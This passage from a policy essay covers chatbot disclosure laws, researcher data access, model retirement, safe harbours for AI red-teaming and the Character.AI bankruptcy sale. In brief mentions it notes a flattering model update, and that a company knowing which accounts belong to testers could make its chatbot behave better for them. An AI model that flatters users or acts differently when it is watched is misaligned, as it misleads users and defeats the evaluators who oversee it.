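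Companies may have a stronger objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make them speak. Courts generally allow laws that require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for California and several other western states found that parts of two California laws probably violated the First Amendment, partly because they made companies express opinions on contested subjects. One part required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content.

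SB 243's requirement to report the number of crisis referrals should be easier to defend in court, because that number is a fact. Virginia's proposed risk assessments would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, although the California rulings don't bind courts in Virginia. Legislators could make such laws easier to defend by requiring specific figures and existing study results instead of companies' opinions of their own products.

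Trade secrets are a legitimate concern when a study describes how a company designs a chatbot's personality. In 2002 another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, because publication could have destroyed the value of the manufacturers' recipes without compensation. But a company can usually disclose that a feature made users lonelier without revealing the instructions or code behind it. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

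The risk to users' privacy depends on what companies have to disclose. SB 243 avoids most of this risk by keeping personal information out of the reports. An anonymised catalogue of incidents would be riskier, because neighbours might recognise an account of a local teenager's suicide. States could reduce that risk by publishing incidents in annual batches, with broad age groups and no locations. ITIF raises a different privacy problem with the CHATBOT Act, under which companies would keep logs of children's conversations. A gay teenager with hostile parents could be in danger if the parents read the logs.

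Reporting can also be expensive for small companies, and some measures exempt them. SB 53's strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Virginia's Senate Bill 796 would have covered only companies with at least 500,000 monthly users. SB 243 has no revenue or user threshold.

Exempting small companies could leave out some of the riskiest products. JCOTS cites a study in which researchers simulated teenagers in a health crisis. Companion chatbots replied appropriately 22.2% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. Many companion apps come from small companies, so it would be fairer to require brief reports from every company and detailed assessments only from large ones. Counting crisis referrals should cost little, because software can do it automatically.

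Like the threat of lawsuits, compulsory disclosure could discourage companies from studying harm. A company could also reduce the number of referrals it reports under SB 243 by making its software less sensitive. Legislators could limit this by specifying what companies must measure. For example, they could require every large chatbot company to ask a random sample of users the same questions about loneliness, sleep and dependence each year, and to publish the answers with the response rate. The results wouldn't show whether the chatbot had caused any problems, but the requirement would stop companies from avoiding awkward findings by not asking these questions.

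### Who has to disclose what

| Measure | Who discloses | What | To whom | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders | Seven companies | Safety tests, research on harm, complaints, employees' concerns and minors' usage | The FTC | Confidential material only in aggregate or without names, in a report expected in 2027 |
| SB 243, now | Companies offering companion chatbots in California | Procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | The public | Yes, on the company's website |
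| SB 243, from July 2027 | The same companies | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, on the office's website |
| SB 53, publications | Developers of the most powerful models | Summaries of new models' features and risks; large developers also publish their procedures for catastrophic risk | The public | Yes, except for trade secrets and other protected information |
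| SB 53, incidents | The same developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| SB 53, internal use | Large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using their own models | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53, employees | Employees who choose to report | Violations of the law; for some employees, catastrophic risks too | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | No, the reports are exempt from public-records requests |
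| JCOTS's proposals (not law) | Chatbot companies | Risk assessments, adverse incidents and complaints | Virginia's health departments | Not specified |
| Virginia House Bill 635 (not law) | Companies offering companion chatbots | Safety test results, anonymised incidents and quarterly figures | The public | Yes |

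## Keeping research tools and records available

Most research on users needs more than the few figures a year that a reporting law guarantees. It depends on tools and records that a company can withdraw or delete. In August 2024, for example, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study Facebook and Instagram.

### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CrowdTangle let people follow public posts on both platforms and see how many reactions each one got. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free. The Columbia Journalism Review investigation *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* describes how the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used it in 2020 to set up an automated Twitter account listing the ten link posts from American pages that drew the most engagement on Facebook. Right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. In the University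 of Technology Sydney article *Meta just closed vital online research tool* (2024), academics say the tool helped them study far-right accounts during the pandemic and check whether Meta's moderation was curbing vaccine misinformation.

According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), the tool covered only public pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that it couldn't measure how many people had seen a post. That is a fair criticism of Roose's list, because a post that angers a few thousand people can get more comments than one that millions scroll past.

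CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, does count views, and Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) found that it searches a much wider range of public posts. But Meta gives access only to academics and nonprofits, which shuts out most newsrooms, and it restricts what users can export. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had used CrowdTangle to detect groups of accounts spreading the same links, and his system sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. He told CJR that the library did not allow this kind of automatic export.

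*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports on a survey in which 32 of 36 respondents said the closure would hinder their work. Eleven had applied to use the Meta Content Library, and four had gained access. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and this one took place three months before the closure, so respondents were describing harm they expected. By July 2025, Meta's review of applications usually took two to four weeks but could take up to six months, according to *Meta Content Library*, Bellingcat's guide for investigators.

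Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much the library left out. They set up an Instagram account for an invented user interested in politics and recorded the posts that Instagram's Explore feed recommended to it before the 2024 American election. When they searched for the same posts in the library, they could find only about half. For one post, Instagram sent the user's browser 236 pieces of information. Researchers could get 100 of these through the library's programming interface and 14 through its web page.

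Meta told senators that the library included personal Instagram accounts only if they had many followers, which may explain part of the gap. Bekavac and Mayer also searched the library months after collecting the posts, so users may have deleted some by then. They compared the library with what a user saw, not with CrowdTangle, so their figures don't show how much researchers lost in the change.

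Facebook could also cut off individual researchers. When it shut down New York University's advertising project in 2021, it disabled the Facebook accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the team, which ended their access to CrowdTangle. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost the Facebook data they had been getting through the project. Facebook objected that the volunteers' browser extension collected information about people who had not consented, and the researchers replied that those people were advertisers. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

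### Tools for studying chatbots

Outsiders need a chatbot company to provide a programming interface for sending a model thousands of prompts, model versions that don't change, a way for users to export their chats, and permission to run test accounts. The company can't offer an exact equivalent of CrowdTangle, because almost all conversations are private.

Programming interfaces, test accounts and exported chats can't fully replace one another. The programming interface is fast and cheap, but it bypasses the app's age settings, its memory of earlier chats and the company's hidden instructions to the model. A model may therefore reply differently to a researcher's software than to a teenager on a phone. Test accounts reach the app itself, but testers often have to type the messages by hand. Of the three, only exported chats show what real people wrote, and research on donated conversations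 would become much harder if companies removed the export button.

Character.AI has already withdrawn one useful source. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of characters people created there. The team included McCoy, whom Facebook had cut off five years earlier. In April 2025 they took the addresses of 840,161 chatbots from a public index on the company's website, then followed links to the creators' other chatbots and collected descriptions of almost 5.8 million. Many of the characters they examined were for romantic role-play, often as someone with power over the user.

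Character.AI has since discontinued the index, so another team would struggle to draw a comparable sample and find out whether the characters changed after the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Part of the record has survived because outside researchers copied it. Kieserman and colleagues plan to share their data on request, with identifying details removed. The data include what creators wrote about their characters, but not what the chatbots said to users.

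### When a model disappears

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code. Researchers had used it in about a hundred papers, and nobody could have rerun those experiments without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers.

Research on users is even harder to repeat. Suppose a psychologist tries in 2027 to repeat OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial. The original participants talked to GPT-4o, but hers have to use a newer model. Unlike the original trial, hers finds that the heaviest users are no more dependent on the chatbot than anyone else. She can't tell whether the earlier correlation was a fluke, her participants are a different kind of people, or the newer model does less to encourage dependence. If she could still use GPT-4o, she could randomly assign half her participants to each model, and a clear difference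 between the groups would show the effect of changing the model. She would also need the original voices and hidden instructions, because the model alone doesn't recreate the product.

Companies withdraw some model versions before outsiders can study them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025. This protected users, but if OpenAI had kept the update available for testing, researchers could have measured how it replied to standard prompts.

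Researchers can compare a model's behavior over time when its dated versions remain available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions, which was possible because OpenAI offered developers both. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%.

Companies' policies on old models vary. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep running the models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it offers. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception and kept it available to paying subscribers.

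OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after many of them protested. It gave about two weeks' notice before removing the model again in February 2026, though developers could still use some versions. Researchers can keep copies of models whose weights are public, but most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini involve models whose weights the companies don't release.

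### A safe harbour for researchers

Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, produce harmful content or collect data automatically, but a safety test may require all three. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour for research that follows stated rules. Companies would promise not to sue or suspend users who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. They could rely on universities or another independent body to decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a quick and fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

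Companies have found it easier to promise not to sue researchers than to promise not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they won't take legal action against people who report security flaws under their disclosure rules, and OpenAI's policy also mentions academic research on model safety. But researchers can still lose their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on AI safety and bias, partly because it thought companies' terms and account suspensions hindered this research more than copyright law did.

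Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal mainly for research on the models themselves. It would protect someone who poses as a suicidal teenager to see how ChatGPT replies. It doesn't clearly protect a psychologist whose volunteers save their chats with a browser extension, because she is studying people and may have no flaw to report. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook for a safe harbour that would have come closer to protecting studies like hers, covering automated collection of public data and temporary research accounts. Facebook didn't adopt it. Bekavac and Mayer had to justify their invented Instagram user against clauses in the platforms' terms for researchers, so their audit could have put their access at risk.

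A loosely written safe harbour could protect harmful conduct. Anyone a company catches extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and genuine academics can do harm too. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge, used a quiz app to collect Facebook data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app. He passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook then severely restricted the interface that many honest researchers relied on.

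Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who follow disclosure rules and respect users' privacy. These conditions work for lawsuits, because a judge can examine afterwards what someone did. They work less well for suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about explosives. Researchers could register their test accounts beforehand and agree to avoid subjects such as biological weapons, which few studies of users' well-being would need. But a company that knew which accounts belonged to testers could make the chatbot behave better for them. An independent body could keep the list and reveal an entry only when the company was about to suspend that account.

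### Chats that users have deleted

Keeping records is more contentious than keeping tools, because users may want the records deleted. In May 2025, in the New York Times copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removes these from its systems within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around newspapers' paywalls might delete those chats, and with them the evidence the publishers needed. OpenAI later had to produce 20 million conversations in the case.

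OpenAI objected that the order to save chats made it break its privacy promises. The order applied to free and ordinary paid accounts, but not to business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The chats it had already saved stayed in a separate system with restricted access.

The publishers' argument also applies to research on individual users. Someone who deletes a conversation about self-harm out of shame removes the kind of record a psychologist would most want to see. But that shame is also a good reason to respect the deletion. A ChatGPT user who deleted a conversation in June 2025 could not stop OpenAI from keeping it for a dispute about newspaper articles.

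A court can often get the evidence it needs while preserving much less data. From a random sample of a million erased chats, experts could estimate the share that show a given behaviour to within about 0.006 percentage points if the true share were 0.1%. But a sample wouldn't help parents whose child's chats weren't in it, so a suit over harm to one user calls for an order to preserve everything in that user's account and leave other people's alone.

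### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. Giella reported in the Newsweek article *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the assets for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to users' profiles, IP addresses, and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged.

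Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the Character.AI app and its data, offering $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the bidder was incorporated only a day before Character.AI selected it. The proposed terms would not have required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit its use of the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, objected, pointing out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

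American bankruptcy law bars a company from selling customers' personal data in breach of its own privacy policy unless an independent ombudsman has had the chance to review the sale and a judge approves it. *Keeping Kids Safe*, a statement from Oregon's justice department (Nguyen, 2026), says the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging. The bidder then revealed its backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

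Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the app so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would not receive accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

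The buyer could still receive the chats of teenagers who had claimed to be adults. The announcement also doesn't cover what will happen to the excluded chats. If the company deletes them, nobody can use them to study how companion chatbots treated children. If it keeps them, a bankrupt company that has sold its product will have to guard some of the most sensitive records in the industry.

Deleting the chats might not remove them from the AI models, which are part of the sale. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that models can retain personal information from their training, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built them. Jones cites a 2022 order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms built with data it had collected from young children through its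 Kurbo programme. The same order for Character.AI would protect children's privacy but destroy the only means of testing how the chatbots had behaved. To avoid this, the court could have an outside expert keep one secure copy of the models for use as evidence.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the states also complained that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not shared with the court, the states or its users.

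Courts and regulators can press for better terms in such sales. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, TTAM Research Institute, run by 23andMe's founder, agreed to buy it for $305 million. TTAM promised extra privacy protections after states raised concerns. Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reported that 17 states and Washington, DC, then accepted the deal, while some others still objected. A judge could in principle also require the buyer of an AI company to keep safety studies and records of model changes, which reveal far less about individual users than chats or genetic data do.

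### Making access last

The simplest remedy is advance notice. Meta announced CrowdTangle's closure five months ahead, and more than 170 people and organisations signed a letter asking it to wait until January 2025. A company could give a year's notice before closing a research tool or withdrawing a widely used model, and run the old and new versions side by side for part of that time. Researchers could then finish their studies and measure how much the versions differ. But notice doesn't help with questions nobody has thought of yet, and a company running out of money may be unable to pay for the extra months.

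An archive held outside an AI company could outlive the company. The University of California, San Francisco hosts a searchable public archive of millions of internal documents that tobacco companies had to release through lawsuits. AI companies' internal findings could go into a similar archive after lawyers had removed users' names. The archive could also hold models, though it would need expensive hardware to run them and strong security to prevent theft. To keep costs down, it could run each old model for only a few weeks a year, when all approved researchers could use it.

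Conversations are harder to archive. In 2010 the Library of Congress agreed to preserve every public tweet. When it stopped collecting every tweet at the end of 2017, it still had not opened the collection to researchers. An archive of private chats would face much stronger objections than one of posts that people had chosen to make public, and it would attract hackers.

It would be safer to keep conversations only for a fixed period. A company could set aside a small random sample, remove names, store it apart from users' accounts and delete it after three years. The rules would have to bar the company from using the sample for training or advertising, or selling it in a bankruptcy. Users who wanted their chats erased sooner could opt out, though this would introduce some selection bias.

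Keeping records for three years would be long enough to investigate most sudden changes in a chatbot's behaviour, but not to study how a 13-year-old's chats relate to her friendships at 20. A researcher doing that study would need the girl's agreement to keep her records longer, and would have to ask her again when she became an adult.
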